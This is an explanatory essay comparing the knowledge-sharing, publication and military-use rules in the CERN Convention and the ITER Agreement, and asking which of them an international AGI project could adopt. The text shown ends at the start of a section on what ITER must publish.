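# Knowledge-sharing rules at CERN and ITER, and which an AGI project could adopt

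## The two organisations and the question an AGI project raises

CERN and ITER are international research organisations that governments founded by treaty. CERN, near Geneva, runs particle accelerators for basic physics. ITER, in southern France, is building an experimental reactor to test whether nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can supply energy on a large scale. Each treaty has rules on who may access the organisation's knowledge and how they may use it.

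Chatham House, a policy institute in London, describes a "CERN for AI" as an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers. The version it discusses at most length would study the safety of AI systems. An AGI project would be a larger undertaking, sponsored or overseen by one or more governments, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. Armies would want its results, and some of those results might be dangerous to publish.

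### What CERN and ITER are

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* opened for signature in Paris on 1 July 1953 and entered into force on 29 September 1954. It commits the member states to collaborate in "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character". The word "nuclear" is left over from that period, since CERN works on neither power stations nor bombs. Its accelerators drive particles such as protons close to the speed of light and make them collide, and physicists study what the collisions produce. They used the largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted decades earlier.

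The Convention also confines CERN to building and running laboratories for research on high-energy particles and sponsoring international cooperation in nuclear research. A new programme must fit within these activities and win the votes of two-thirds of all the member states. These rules limit in advance the kinds of discoveries CERN can make, as well as its spending.

Twelve European states founded CERN. It now has 25 members, according to CERN's *Our Member States*, most recently Estonia (2024) and Slovenia (2025). All but Israel are European. Another eleven countries, including India, Pakistan and Ukraine, are associate members, and the United States and Japan have observer status for the Large Hadron Collider. Each full member has one vote in the governing Council, regardless of how much it pays. Over 600 institutes and universities use CERN's facilities, and funding agencies from member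 and non-member states pay for most of the experiments. With so many outside scientists using its machines, CERN would find it hard to keep results to itself even if its Convention allowed that.

ITER is half a century younger than CERN. Seven parties signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006, and the organisation formally came into being in 2007. The parties are China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the countries of the European Union take part. ITER's purpose is to demonstrate "the scientific and technological feasibility of fusion energy for peaceful purposes".

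The machine is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons. ITER's *In a Few Lines* gives a target of 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. The European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts from 24 in 1997. ITER is a test for power stations that might come later, and will not generate electricity itself. Progress is slow. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers had installed six of the nine sections of the machine's core by July 2026. Its *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the last European section of the reaction chamber arrived in October. Research should start in 2034, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most readily, should follow in 2039.

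The way members pay for ITER explains much of its approach to sharing knowledge. Europe bears 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six parties 9.1 percent each, but ITER receives nine-tenths of the contributions as finished components, systems and buildings. A company in Japan or Russia makes a part, often using methods it developed long before, and ships it to France. The engineers who assemble and repair the machine then need to understand that part, and the other governments want to learn enough to build their own fusion plants. The parties therefore had to agree beforehand on what knowledge each would share. According to ITER, each member pays part of the costs and benefits from all the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates. The ITER Agreement sets different terms for different uses of that property.

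ITER also makes decisions differently from CERN. The most important ones, such as admitting a new member, must be unanimous, so any member can block them. On most others, the members seek consensus, and if they can't reach it, they vote, with votes weighted to reflect their contributions.

CERN and ITER treated Russia differently after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, as Chatham House notes, and in the same month suspended the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics centre near Moscow, as an observer. Russia remains a full member of ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes this as a dilemma for the EU, which has sanctioned Russia but still relies on Russian expertise and technology for the reactor. Part of the difference is legal, since Russia was only an observer at CERN,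 while the ITER Agreement lets parties join and withdraw but has no article on expelling one. A government that joins a project on ITER's terms should expect to remain partners with the other members, and to keep sharing knowledge with them, even during a political conflict.

Membership can also change indirectly. The United Kingdom is still in CERN, but it left ITER when it left Euratom after Brexit. ITER honours its existing contracts with British companies and institutes but signs no new ones.

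### Four kinds of knowledge

A joint laboratory can produce or receive knowledge of several kinds, and the law treats each differently.

A scientific result, such as the existence of the Higgs boson, is a finding about how the world behaves. Nobody can own a result, though someone can own the copyright in the article that reports it.

A patentable invention is a new device or process that passes the tests of patent law, such as a better joint between two superconducting cables. A patent from the state gives the inventor the right, usually for twenty years, to stop others from making, using or selling the joint. In return, the inventor must describe it in a public document.

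A trade secret is valuable knowledge that its holder keeps confidential. Suppose a steelmaker has found the order of welds that keeps a thick chamber wall from warping. A patent would show competitors how to do it, so the company records the sequence in an internal manual and locks the manual away. The ITER Agreement's annex on intellectual property covers such knowledge only if it is unpublished and documented, in writing or otherwise. The owner must also have kept it confidential and not passed it to anyone who was free to repeat it, and it must not be generally available from another source. Because the knowledge must be documented, the definition excludes the best welder's feel for the torch if nobody has written it down.

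Classified information is information that a government restricts by law for security reasons, such as the design of a nuclear warhead. The state decides who may know it, regardless of who discovered it. A company can sue when its trade secret leaks, but a person who leaks classified information can go to prison.

Knowledge can move from one kind to another. The steelmaker might patent its weld sequence after all, or describe it in a journal once it is no longer worth protecting. If the sequence also made submarine hulls stronger, a government might classify it. Knowledge that has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses is called dual-use. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, recalled on ITER's twentieth anniversary that fusion also began as a military technology, in a race between the Soviet Union and the United States. The Russian newspaper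 Взгляд reported his remarks in *Глава Росатома Лихачев назвал Россию одним из лидеров мировой термоядерной гонки* (2026).

The owner of an invention or a trade secret can also license it, which means giving others permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. The owner keeps the property and decides who may use it, for what kind of work, in which countries, for how long and at what price.

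Publishing, licensing and secrecy are separate acts rather than points on one scale from open to closed. Publishing lets everyone learn something but does not always let them use it. Anyone may read the patent on the cable joint, but a factory that copies the joint without a licence breaks the law. Licensing lets a particular party use something, and others may learn nothing from it, as when the steelmaker lends its manual to one partner under a promise of confidentiality. Secrecy withholds the knowledge itself, so the question of how outsiders may use it does not arise.

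They also differ in how far the owner can reverse the decision. A government can later publish what it kept secret, but it cannot make a published paper secret again. A confidential licence is partly reversible. The owner can end the permission, but the partner has already read the manual, so the owner then depends on the partner's promise and on whatever court or treaty enforces it.

ITER must make its scientific results widely available, after a delay that leaves time to protect inventions. CERN patents and licenses some of its technology, so the shorthand "CERN is open, ITER is closed" is misleading.

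### An AGI project and its possible sponsors

An AGI project would be dual-use almost by definition, because a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work humans do could help to design a vaccine or a weapon, or to plan a military campaign. In fusion, the civilian and military machines are different objects, and inspectors can tell a tokamak from a bomb. With AGI, the same model could do both civilian and military work.

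Even the more modest safety laboratory that Chatham House considers would have trouble getting access to models. Its staff might need to be able to copy the most advanced models to test them, and copying could hurt the companies that built them and let the models spread before anyone had tested them properly. The companies would also want to keep their data and engineering insights secret. The steelmaker with its weld sequence is in a similar position, but a secret at ITER is usually a way to make one part, whereas the copied model may be an AI laboratory's whole product.

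How much of this matters depends on who sponsors the project.

If one state runs an AGI project alone, no other government has a claim on the results. The state can set secrecy rules under its own law and decide what to share with its own companies and universities, and with foreigners. CERN's and ITER's rules could still be useful as promises to the outside world, but no partner could hold the state to them.

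A group of allies has to write a treaty or something close to one. Its members want to share secrets only with each other, so they need some confidence that no ally will leak what another has shared. CERN is the closer precedent, though a loose one. Its founders included neutral Sweden and Switzerland as well as communist Yugoslavia, which left in 1961, and today's associate members include both India and Pakistan. It could admit such different countries partly because its members were not trying to keep the physics secret.

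The hardest case is a group that includes rivals, as ITER does. Secrecy towards outsiders does little for such a group, because the governments each member worries about most are already inside. Each member needs some assurance about how the others will use what they learn. In AI, the main rivals are the United States and China, where Chatham House notes that most leading laboratories are based. Chatham House also doubts that a new international body is as easy to start now as it was after the Second World War.

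Rival states have shared a laboratory at ITER for twenty years. Likhachev said that Russia had never raised the question of leaving. He is not a neutral witness, but Russia's continued membership supports his claim. For all of that time, however, commercial fusion has been a distant prospect. In the same remarks, reported by Взгляд, he saw growing signs of a new race as commercial fusion comes closer, with China and the United States building their own machines. Governments that expected AGI within a few years would start at the stage that fusion is only now approaching, so ITER's record is weaker evidence that they would cooperate than it appears.

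An AGI project needs a rule on who learns what, and for which purposes, whoever its sponsors are. A partner government might receive the research findings, a working copy of the model, or only the model's outputs. It might be allowed to share these with its universities and companies but not with its army, and someone would have to be able to detect whether the army had received them. The members of CERN and ITER have already agreed on such rules for particle physics and fusion, in treaties that are in force. The question is which of those rules, alone or in combination, would still work for knowledge that has great military value and may do harm once it is public.

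## What the two treaties say about military use

CERN and ITER each have a rule about military use, but the rules bind different parties. CERN's non-military clause limits the work that the laboratory itself may take on, while ITER's peaceful-use obligation limits what governments may do with the technology they get from the project. An air force can therefore use a CERN paper to build a better radar without breaking any rule, but a government that puts a magnet developed for ITER into a warship is probably violating its obligation.

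### The wording of CERN's clause

Article II.1 of the Convention defines CERN's field as fundamental nuclear research. Its second sentence states that the Organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires CERN to publish its results.

The rule binds the Organization (the legal body in Geneva, with its Council, Director-General and staff) but not its member states. Hof (2025) notes in *Fusion divided* that the British cabinet decided to develop thermonuclear weapons in 1954, the year the Convention took effect. Britain was a founding member of CERN, but the decision did not break any commitment it had made as a member.

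CERN's Convention puts visiting scientists whom the Council invites to work at the laboratory under the authority of the Director-General, so CERN can decide what they do on its site but not what they do when they go home. Staff members are more restricted because they may not take instructions from any government. Even a member state's defence ministry therefore cannot direct a CERN engineer.

The clause excludes "work for military requirements", so it limits the purposes for which CERN can work. CERN would have to refuse a ministry's request to design a detector for tracking submarines, but it would not breach the clause if a navy adapted a detector that CERN had designed for physics. Hof summarises the Convention as restricting CERN to fundamental studies "with no military applications", which is broader than the text. CERN could hardly guarantee that its results have no military applications,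 because it must make them available to everyone, including armies.

The Convention's English phrase "have no concern with" is odd, but the French text carries equal authority. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), written with Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, the physicist John Ellis of King's College London finds the French version clearer. In French, CERN "s'abstient de toute activité à fins militaires", which he translates as "refrains from any activity for military purposes". Under this wording too, whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose.

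In Ellis's account, CERN's practice goes further than either text. To his knowledge, CERN has always applied the rule strictly and has refused to work with institutes that do military research. He describes visiting a research group with a CERN Director-General to discuss working together. While Ellis was briefly out of the room, the hosts revealed that they also worked on military lasers, and he returned to find the mood had turned cold. Another institute approached CERN, which ended the discussion after learning that the institute worked on ballistic missiles. CERN does work with some establishments that have military groups, but only with their civilian staff, and only if a fence across the campus separates the two.

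Ellis does not name the institutes, the countries or the Director-General, so nobody can check these stories. He also tells them in a paper opposing military research at civilian laboratories. The stories are good evidence of how a physicist close to CERN understands the rule, but weaker evidence that CERN has always applied it.

CERN also extends the rule by contract. About 12,000 outside researchers from over 100 countries carry out most of the experiments. Ellis reports that non-member countries sign cooperation agreements that limit their use of the cooperation's results to non-military purposes. The memoranda that govern individual experiments contain similar wording. Unlike the Convention, these agreements cover the later use of results. However, they do not bind a physicist in a country that signed nothing, who can read the same results in a journal. Ellis concedes that CERN would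 find it difficult to check whether every outside scientist respects its peaceful mission.

CERN's general principles for the use of AI include the same idea. The ninth is that "any use of AI at CERN must be for non-military purposes only". The principles apply to staff and to anyone who uses CERN's computers, so they reach more people than the Convention's clause does. They cover software that CERN buys as well as software it writes. But they only concern the use of AI at CERN, so an army could still use an AI method that CERN physicists had published.

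### Why the founders kept the army out

CERN's founders adopted the clause after several years of trying to collaborate on nuclear physics without working on nuclear weapons. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who led one of the planning groups, writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that atomic energy made governments willing to fund physics, but also secretive and inclined to work alone.

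The idea of a shared European laboratory became public in December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie proposing an international research institution that would be too expensive for any one country. De Broglie's message did not mention nuclear physics, but Dautry did, and the conference passed a resolution that stressed the peaceful side of nuclear science.

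By June 1950, according to Kowarski, the physicists had decided to choose a subject close to uranium fission but outside it, because governments insisted on secrecy about fission. High-energy physics was the obvious choice. It needed large machines, and success in it would indirectly help each country's own nuclear research.

At a UNESCO meeting in Florence that month, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional laboratories. Many Europeans assumed he meant a laboratory with both an accelerator and a nuclear reactor, like Brookhaven in New York. The historian John Krige shows in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that Rabi did not want a reactor. Governments associated reactors with atomic power, and Rabi thought each would put its national interest and private dealings with Washington ahead of a joint laboratory with a reactor.

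Germany was another reason, because an Allied law of 1946 barred Germans from applied nuclear physics and from building reactors. The French were promoting a laboratory with a reactor, which Krige writes in *CERN's early history revisited* would necessarily have excluded Germany. An accelerator laboratory could admit the Germans, and it also appealed to their neighbours because it let German physics recover inside an international body that confined it to non-military research.

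Switzerland had its own interest in keeping the laboratory civilian. Strasser's *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* describes how the Swiss government tried to "demilitarize" CERN, and how belonging to such an institution supported Swiss neutrality. The planners chose Geneva as the site in October 1952. The local communist party opposed the laboratory, but over 70 percent of voters supported it in a referendum.

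The rule against military work appeared late in CERN's founding documents. Eleven governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952 to plan the laboratory. Its preamble mentions the progress of knowledge and the living conditions of mankind but contains no promise to avoid military work. The planners discussed a draft of the permanent Convention in January and March 1953. According to CERN, a drafting committee then spent the last week of June finishing it, and delegates of nine countries signed it on 1 July. The signed Convention includes the promise in its article on the organisation's purposes, in the same sentence as the duty to publish.

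The promises to publish results and to do no military work support each other. Publishing makes a laboratory a poor place to develop a weapon, because enemies can read the results too, and a laboratory that does no military work has much less reason to keep secrets from its members. Krige describes CERN as a "declassified zone" where European physicists could talk freely about their latest research. Having no secrets to leak mattered in 1950, when US officials worried that communist scientists in France's atomic energy commission would pass information to the Soviet Union.

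The founders' American supporters expected some military benefit. Alan Waterman, who directed the US National Science Foundation, told a government commission in 1952 that some of America's most vital weapons, such as radar and the atomic bomb, came from "open, unclassified fundamental scientific research abroad". Krige argues that strong basic science in Europe would help American technology at a time when the hydrogen bomb was drawing American physicists back into weapons laboratories. He adds that CERN could help with informal intelligence gathering, since visiting Americans could talk to Soviet physicists and judge how good they were. On this reading, the clause was an agreement about what CERN itself would do, and some of CERN's supporters knew that armies would benefit from the results.

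In 1958, CERN had to decide whether this arrangement allowed it to study fusion. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied fusion in secret, mainly to develop thermonuclear weapons. That year they declassified their research on using magnets to hold the hot gas, the approach ITER uses. CERN's management proposed a joint study group with Euratom, and CERN's scientific advisers asked whether it fitted the Convention. Hof recounts that Patrick Blackett objected that the subject went beyond basic research and could lead to trouble over patents. Cornelis Bakker, the Director-General, replied that cooperation must not change CERN's policy of being "a completely open institute". The advisers agreed after Edoardo Amaldi argued that the group could leave out practical applications. The group met a few times, but national rivalries prevented a joint programme, and CERN went back to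 accelerators.

CERN could consider fusion only because governments had already declassified part of the research. They kept fusion by lasers and particle beams secret because the physics was too close to that of a bomb. CERN's founders chose its subject partly because it was far from weapons. CERN's rule has worked for that subject, and for a few months it also covered the newly declassified fusion research. CERN has never had to apply the rule to research that its members wanted for their armies, and they would want the results of an AGI project for that purpose.

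### ITER's Article 20

ITER's founders could not choose a subject as far from weapons as CERN's, because the reactor will burn tritium, which weapon designers also use to increase the power of nuclear bombs. The founders therefore wrote a rule that still applies to the technology after it leaves the laboratory.

Article 20.1 of the ITER Agreement, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, limits the ITER Organization and the members to peaceful use of any material, equipment or technology "generated or received" under the Agreement. This includes what a member develops for the project and what it receives from the others, such as a Japanese drawing that a Korean team needs to fit two parts together. The obligation therefore applies to governments, including in what they do at home.

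Article 20.1 also exempts technology that members acquired or developed independently of the Agreement. They keep their rights over it and may use it for their own purposes. Without this exemption, no country with an arms industry could have sent ITER its best components, since doing so might have barred its own army from using them.

Article 20.2 bars the transfer of the project's material, equipment or technology to third parties for making nuclear weapons or "for any non-peaceful purposes". The rule depends on what the third party will do with them, so a member may pass a cable design to a foreign hospital that builds scanners, but not to a foreign missile factory.

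Under Article 20.5, the Agreement does not require members to transfer anything contrary to national export controls or related laws. A government can therefore withhold technology that the project would otherwise entitle its partners to receive. Altmann and colleagues point out that the European Union's 2021 export regulation covers emails and cloud data as well as goods, though it exempts basic research and knowledge already in the public domain. CERN's members have an even wider right to withhold. Each may refuse to communicate any information if it thinks this would harm its security, even if no export law applies.

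A member that withdraws from ITER remains bound by the duties it took on before it left, so it could not leave in order to put the technology into weapons. France, as the host state, must also continue to respect Article 20 after the ITER Organization hands over the site for dismantling. It is less clear whether the other members remain bound once the Agreement expires, because the article on duration contains no similar requirement for them. The Agreement runs for 35 years, to about 2042, and the Council may extend it by up to ten years.

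Article 20 of the ITER agreement does not define "peaceful". A member could argue that defending its coast is peaceful, or that the word rules out weapons but not a patrol ship's engine. CERN's phrase, "military requirements", leaves less room for this argument, because a coastguard cutter and a destroyer may both serve peace but only the destroyer is clearly military.

### Who can enforce the rules

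CERN's Council can stop military work before it starts, because it approves the laboratory's programmes and can dismiss the Director-General. Under the original 1953 text of the Convention, disputes between member states over its meaning go to the International Court of Justice if the Council cannot settle them, unless the states agree on another method. The same text lets two-thirds of the members expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations.

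A member state whose army used CERN's results would break no obligation, because the non-military clause binds only the Organization. A member could ask the court whether a CERN programme amounted to military work, but it could not bring another member to court for using published results.

ITER's members have promised much more than CERN's, but nobody can compel them to keep the promise. Suppose Korea suspected that India had used ITER technology in a weapon. Under Article 25, the two governments would first consult. If that failed, either could request mediation by the chair of the Council, or by a representative of an uninvolved member if the chair came from Korea or India. The mediator would have to hold a meeting within 30 days and conclude it within another 60, and would then write a report with a recommendation. If India rejected the recommendation, the dispute could go to arbitration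 only if India agreed.

The Agreement also gives Korea no right to inspect an Indian laboratory. The members must take "appropriate measures" to carry out Article 20, and the Council must set a policy on peaceful use and non-proliferation. But the Council must decide that policy unanimously, so India could veto any tightening aimed at itself. Under general treaty law, the other parties can also suspend a treaty towards a state that has seriously breached it, but they must all agree first that the breach happened and then that they should suspend the treaty.

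| | CERN's non-military clause | ITER's peaceful-use obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | CERN itself. Outside institutes accept similar limits by contract. | The ITER Organization and all its members |
| What is restricted | Work that CERN does for military requirements | Non-peaceful use of material, equipment or technology generated or received under the Agreement |
| What remains free | Members' own military research, and military use of published results | Technology that members acquired or developed independently |
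| Onward use by third parties | The Convention sets no limit | No transfer for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose |
| When a state may withhold knowledge | When it considers that sharing would harm its security | When export controls or related laws forbid the transfer |
| Enforcement | Council control over programmes; the International Court of Justice for disputes between members; expulsion for breach of a member's own duties | Consultation, then mediation; arbitration only by agreement; no expulsion |

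### Antimatter and defence customers

In the 1980s the physicist André Gsponer and others claimed that CERN's antimatter research had value for weapons. Antimatter is of military interest because its particles annihilate when they meet ordinary matter, releasing all their mass as energy. But even if the claim were correct, CERN would have broken its Convention only if it did the research to meet a military need, for instance under a contract with a defence ministry or to a weapons laboratory's specification.

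The claim works better as a criticism of the clause itself. If CERN physicists learn to make and store antimatter for the sake of physics and publish their methods, a weapons laboratory may use them. A rule like ITER's would bar member governments from using the project's antimatter technology in a bomb, whatever the research was originally for. A promise about purposes helps keep a laboratory's own work peaceful, but does little to prevent others from using its discoveries to cause harm.

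When CERN licenses technology to a company with defence customers, who the company sells to matters less than what it asks CERN to do. Suppose a firm that sells to hospitals and armies wants to manufacture a radiation detector that CERN developed for its experiments. The licence alone would not breach the clause, because CERN did not develop the detector for an army. If the firm then asked CERN to adapt the detector for a missile, CERN would have to decline.

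CERN could add a ban on military use to the licence, as it does in its cooperation agreements. The Convention does not require this, and CERN has not always tried to control military use. The copyright page of Kowarski's account, which CERN published in 1961, offers any invention described there for free use by "research institutions, manufacturers and others". CERN made no exception for arms manufacturers, though it reserved the right to oppose anyone who tried to patent such an invention.

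### Russia at CERN and at ITER

CERN's Council decided at the end of 2023 not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes, which expired in 2024. It kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which declares that its results "can be used only for peaceful purposes". That cooperation was continuing under restrictive conditions when Altmann and colleagues wrote in 2025.

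The non-military clause did not decide either question. Altmann and colleagues treat CERN's break with Russia as a sanction for the invasion of Ukraine, and the clause does not bar work with scientists from a country at war. If it did, CERN could not have hosted Indians and Pakistanis, or Americans and Iranians. The Council also did not need to prove that a Russian institute had misused CERN's results, because it only had to let the agreements lapse. Altmann and colleagues name one earlier exclusion, of Serbia and Montenegro in 1993, which followed a mandatory UN Security Council decision.

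They oppose the break and warn that scientists who lose their place at CERN may turn to military research. That is possible, but they give no evidence that anyone has done so. A supporter of the break could reply that physicists who stay at CERN also gain skills an army can use. The clause doesn't resolve this, because it covers what CERN does and not what its visitors learn.

ITER's members have no separate agreement with Russia that they can let lapse, and the treaty requires them to apply its rules on information and intellectual property equally to every member. Any member except Euratom, the host party, may withdraw after ten years. Euratom therefore cannot expel Russia or leave ITER unless Russia consents to ending or amending the treaty.

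Russia also remains bound by Article 20. Its war in Ukraine does not in itself breach that article, which covers only the use of ITER's technology. If Russia used a component or design from the project in a weapon, the other members could pursue the breach through consultation and mediation. In the meantime, their most practical protection is Article 20.5, under which a European or American government that feared such use could refuse an export licence. But a refusal only works for technology that Russia does not yet have, and the members have been sharing designs with it for two decades.

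### A magnet for the navy

The hardest questions about Article 20 arise when a member wants to use the technology itself. Suppose a company in Japan develops a superconducting magnet for ITER, with coils that carry current without resistance, and the Japanese navy wants it for a compact engine for a ship.

The government would first have to establish whether the company designed the magnet before it won the ITER contract. If it did, the exemption for independent technology applies and the navy may use the magnet. If the company developed the magnet to fulfil the contract, Article 20.1 applies. A magnet would probably combine an old cable with a new joint or cooling method. The Agreement's annex on intellectual property has a separate term for improvements to existing property, but Article 20 does not use that term and gives no method for dividing a mixed design. The navy could try to use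 the old parts and replace the new ones.

The problem would remain even if the company owned the invention. The annex allows a contractor to acquire the rights to what it invents, but treats the contractor's work as work that the member does through the contractor. The navy is part of the Japanese government, so if it buys the magnet, Japan is using technology generated under the Agreement and needs a peaceful purpose for it. A scanner on a navy hospital ship would qualify, but the engine of a destroyer almost certainly would not.

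The case is more complicated in Europe, because the member there is Euratom, and France is not itself a party to the Agreement. A lawyer could argue that Euratom must prevent the French navy from using the magnet because the Agreement applies throughout Euratom's territory, or that France counts as a third party, to which nobody may transfer the magnet for a non-peaceful purpose. Either argument probably leads to the same result, but France would have more room to contest it than Japan would.

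The other members would still have to find out about the military use. A magnet in a ship's engine room is hard to see from outside, and a navy that had only learned from ITER's design could say that its own engineers had arrived at the same solution. A magnet at least has drawings, a manufacturer and a delivery record, whereas software can be copied from the project to a ministry without any shipment.

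If CERN had developed the same magnet for an accelerator and published the design, the Convention would let any navy build it but would bar CERN's engineers from helping install it in the ship.

### Pressure on civilian research in Europe

European governments have begun to question whether civilian laboratories should avoid military work. In January 2024 the European Commission issued a white paper calling for more support for dual-use research, and in March the German research ministry proposed incentives for civilian and military institutes to work together. The Commission's defence plan of March 2025, *ReArm Europe Plan/Readiness 2030*, directs the European Innovation Council to invest in dual-use technology and includes AI among its priorities.

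The argument spread in June 2024 to DESY, an accelerator centre in Hamburg and one of CERN's closest partners. DESY's guiding principles commit it to peaceful research, and its directors opened a discussion on whether that restriction was still appropriate. Opponents at the laboratory started a petition against lifting it. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, argues that military projects would limit access to its machines, drive away foreign funding and make the site a possible target in a war. Russia paid about 27 percent of the construction cost of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates, and Glazov doubts that foreign partners would invest in that way again if DESY did military research.

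The governments can argue that a country that needs better defences and has a limited number of physicists may not want to keep its best laboratories out of the effort. Altmann and colleagues answer that the work belongs in separate military institutes, though a second set of institutes would cost more and compete for the same people. Ellis thinks DESY could perhaps continue to work with CERN if it separated its military and civilian groups, but he fears that doing so would permanently change the institute.

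CERN is better protected against this pressure than DESY. A national laboratory can reconsider its own principles, and a parliament can override them, as Bavaria's did in 2024 by banning such commitments at its universities. Every member state must accept an amendment to CERN's Convention in writing, so a single government that wants CERN to stay civilian can keep the clause in force.

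## What each organisation must publish, and when

CERN and ITER must both publish their scientific results. CERN's Convention sets no conditions on this, while the ITER Agreement allows a delay so that ITER can first protect its inventions. In practice, CERN also delays outsiders' access to some of its knowledge and patents some of its inventions.

### What CERN's Convention requires

The Convention requires CERN to ensure that the results of its experiments and theoretical research are "published or otherwise made generally available".

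These words cover both a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass and a calculation that nobody has tested yet. A journal article, a public database or a report that anyone could order would satisfy the duty. A report sent only to the 25 member governments would not be "generally available".

The sentence also leaves several questions open. It sets no deadline, so a team may spend two years checking a measurement before publishing it. It doesn't require CERN to make results free of charge, and for decades libraries paid for the journals in which physicists published. It doesn't rule out patents either, so CERN can publish how an invention works and still charge companies for using it. It is unclear whether "results" include the collision data behind a measurement or the design of the magnet that steered the beam. CERN has answered most of these questions in its own policies, which it can change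 without amending the treaty.

The Convention lets member states withhold their own information from CERN on security grounds, but gives CERN no similar right to withhold its own discoveries.

CERN's policy on papers is stricter than the Convention. It requires CERN authors to publish their original research open access, so anyone can read it online for free. The standard licence also lets anyone copy and reuse the text if they credit the authors. In a working draft reviewing its open science policy, CERN reports that over 96 percent of its articles in 2023 and 2024 were open access. It pays for open access publishing from a central fund and through agreements with publishers. It encourages visiting scientists, who work for other institutes, to publish on similar terms.

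### Why collision data come out years later

The Large Hadron Collider's four large experiments are ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. Each has an international collaboration of up to 3,000 scientists that runs it and has its own governing board. All four endorsed CERN's open data policy (2020), which treats data differently depending on how much they have been processed.

Each experiment publishes the numbers behind a paper's graphs along with the paper, and also releases simplified samples for teaching. The long delay applies to reconstructed data, which physicists need to make a new measurement or look for a new particle. Software produces these data by turning the detector's electrical signals into a list of particles with their energies and directions.

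Under the policy, experiments aim to start releasing reconstructed data within five years of the end of a run, which is a period of several years when the collider takes data. They may withhold data that their members are still analysing, but must release the full set when the collaboration closes.

Each collaboration decides how much to release and when. CMS normally releases half its data six years after recording them and the rest within ten years, but it releases no more than 20 percent of the data while it still plans to record more collisions of a similar kind (CMS, 2020). LHCb releases half its data five years after a run ends and all of them after ten. ATLAS releases 25 percent of a run's data after five years, according to its *CERN Open Data Policy*, and plans to raise this to 50 percent later (Marshall, 2026, *ATLAS Open Data (and AI)*). Marshall estimates that about a tenth of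 ATLAS's data are public.

The collaborations asked for these delays to address their members' concerns, not because they thought the data were dangerous. Boyd (2023), in *Designing and implementing the LHC Open Data policy at CERN*, reports that scientists who had spent years designing and building the detectors did not want to lose "ownership" of the data. Managers feared that people would analyse public data instead of helping to run the experiment, and that outsiders would make spurious claims. Boyd calls the delay key to overcoming this resistance. Boyd (2024), in *CERN Open Data*, explains that the collaborations also limited how much data they released, so that their own members would have little reason to publish from the open data instead of writing a joint paper. The delay therefore rewards the people who built and run the detectors by letting them use the data first.

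The experiments have released data, but sometimes late. *LHC experiments and their Open Data* (Carrera Jarrin, 2021) reports that CMS had released most of its proton collision data from 2010 to 2012, including data that physicists used to discover the Higgs boson. LHCb was due to release all its data from that run by the end of 2022 but finished a year later. ATLAS was due to release its first large research dataset by the end of 2023 and did so in July 2024. Marshall says that the main limit at ATLAS is the effort needed to prepare the data, and that he has met no resistance in principle to well-justified requests for more.

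CERN does not plan to release raw data, the detectors' unprocessed signals, except in small samples. The raw data are too large and complex for outsiders to use, and even members of the collaborations have no general direct access to them. CERN also warns users of the reconstructed data that they will lack the unwritten knowledge the collaborations have built up over decades.

### Software, hardware and the World Wide Web

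CERN makes its software open source wherever possible, so anyone may read, change and redistribute the code. Some important software has to stay closed, for instance because of a specific security concern, and CERN planned for teams to document the reason. For hardware, CERN wrote the CERN Open Hardware Licence, and it puts designs in a public repository. A company can build and sell devices from these designs if it follows the licence.

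CERN's most famous release, the World Wide Web software, is older than any of these policies. Tim Berners-Lee invented the Web at CERN in 1989 to help physicists at different institutes share information. On 30 April 1993, CERN gave up its intellectual property rights in a simple browser, a server and a library of common code, putting them in the public domain. Anyone could then build on them without paying CERN or asking its permission.

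The Convention probably did not require CERN to put the Web's code in the public domain. The Web was a tool for physicists and not obviously a result of experimental or theoretical work. Even if it was, CERN could have published the code and charged for its use. CERN later released a version under an open licence instead and kept the copyright. This gave it more control over how others used the code, because anyone can add to public-domain software and keep the new version closed.

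### Patents, licences and spin-off companies

CERN adopted a policy on managing intellectual property in 2010 and repeated the policy's principles in a later one on spin-off companies (CERN, 2018). It gives spreading a technology priority over earning money from it. It can spread a technology by licensing it to an established company or a start-up, or by releasing it openly. CERN must make its scientific results available to everyone, but it prefers to transfer technology to companies in its member states.

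CERN can also grant an exclusive licence if a company needs to invest heavily to bring a technology to market. The licence must be limited to specific fields of application and a limited time, and the company must meet agreed milestones. If CERN gave a start-up the exclusive right to use a detector chip in dental scanners for five years, other companies could still ask to use the chip in telescopes, and anyone could read the patent. CERN may let a start-up delay its licence fees and royalties, but it doesn't invest in the company or sit on its board.

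The policy also rules out technology transfer for military applications, which the Convention does not do. CERN should therefore refuse to license a radiation detector to a company that wants to use it in a missile. But CERN can't enforce this exclusion for its open-source software, because it releases that software under licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use. An arms manufacturer can download and use the code like anyone else.

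How long CERN keeps knowledge confidential depends on the kind of knowledge. Reconstructed data usually stay within a collaboration for at least five years, and some stay there until the collaboration closes. CERN has to keep an invention secret until it applies for a patent, because European law does not normally allow a patent on something already public. When CERN licenses unpublished know-how to a company, the contract can require both parties to keep it confidential. The open science policy sets no date by which CERN must release closed software.

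### What ITER must publish

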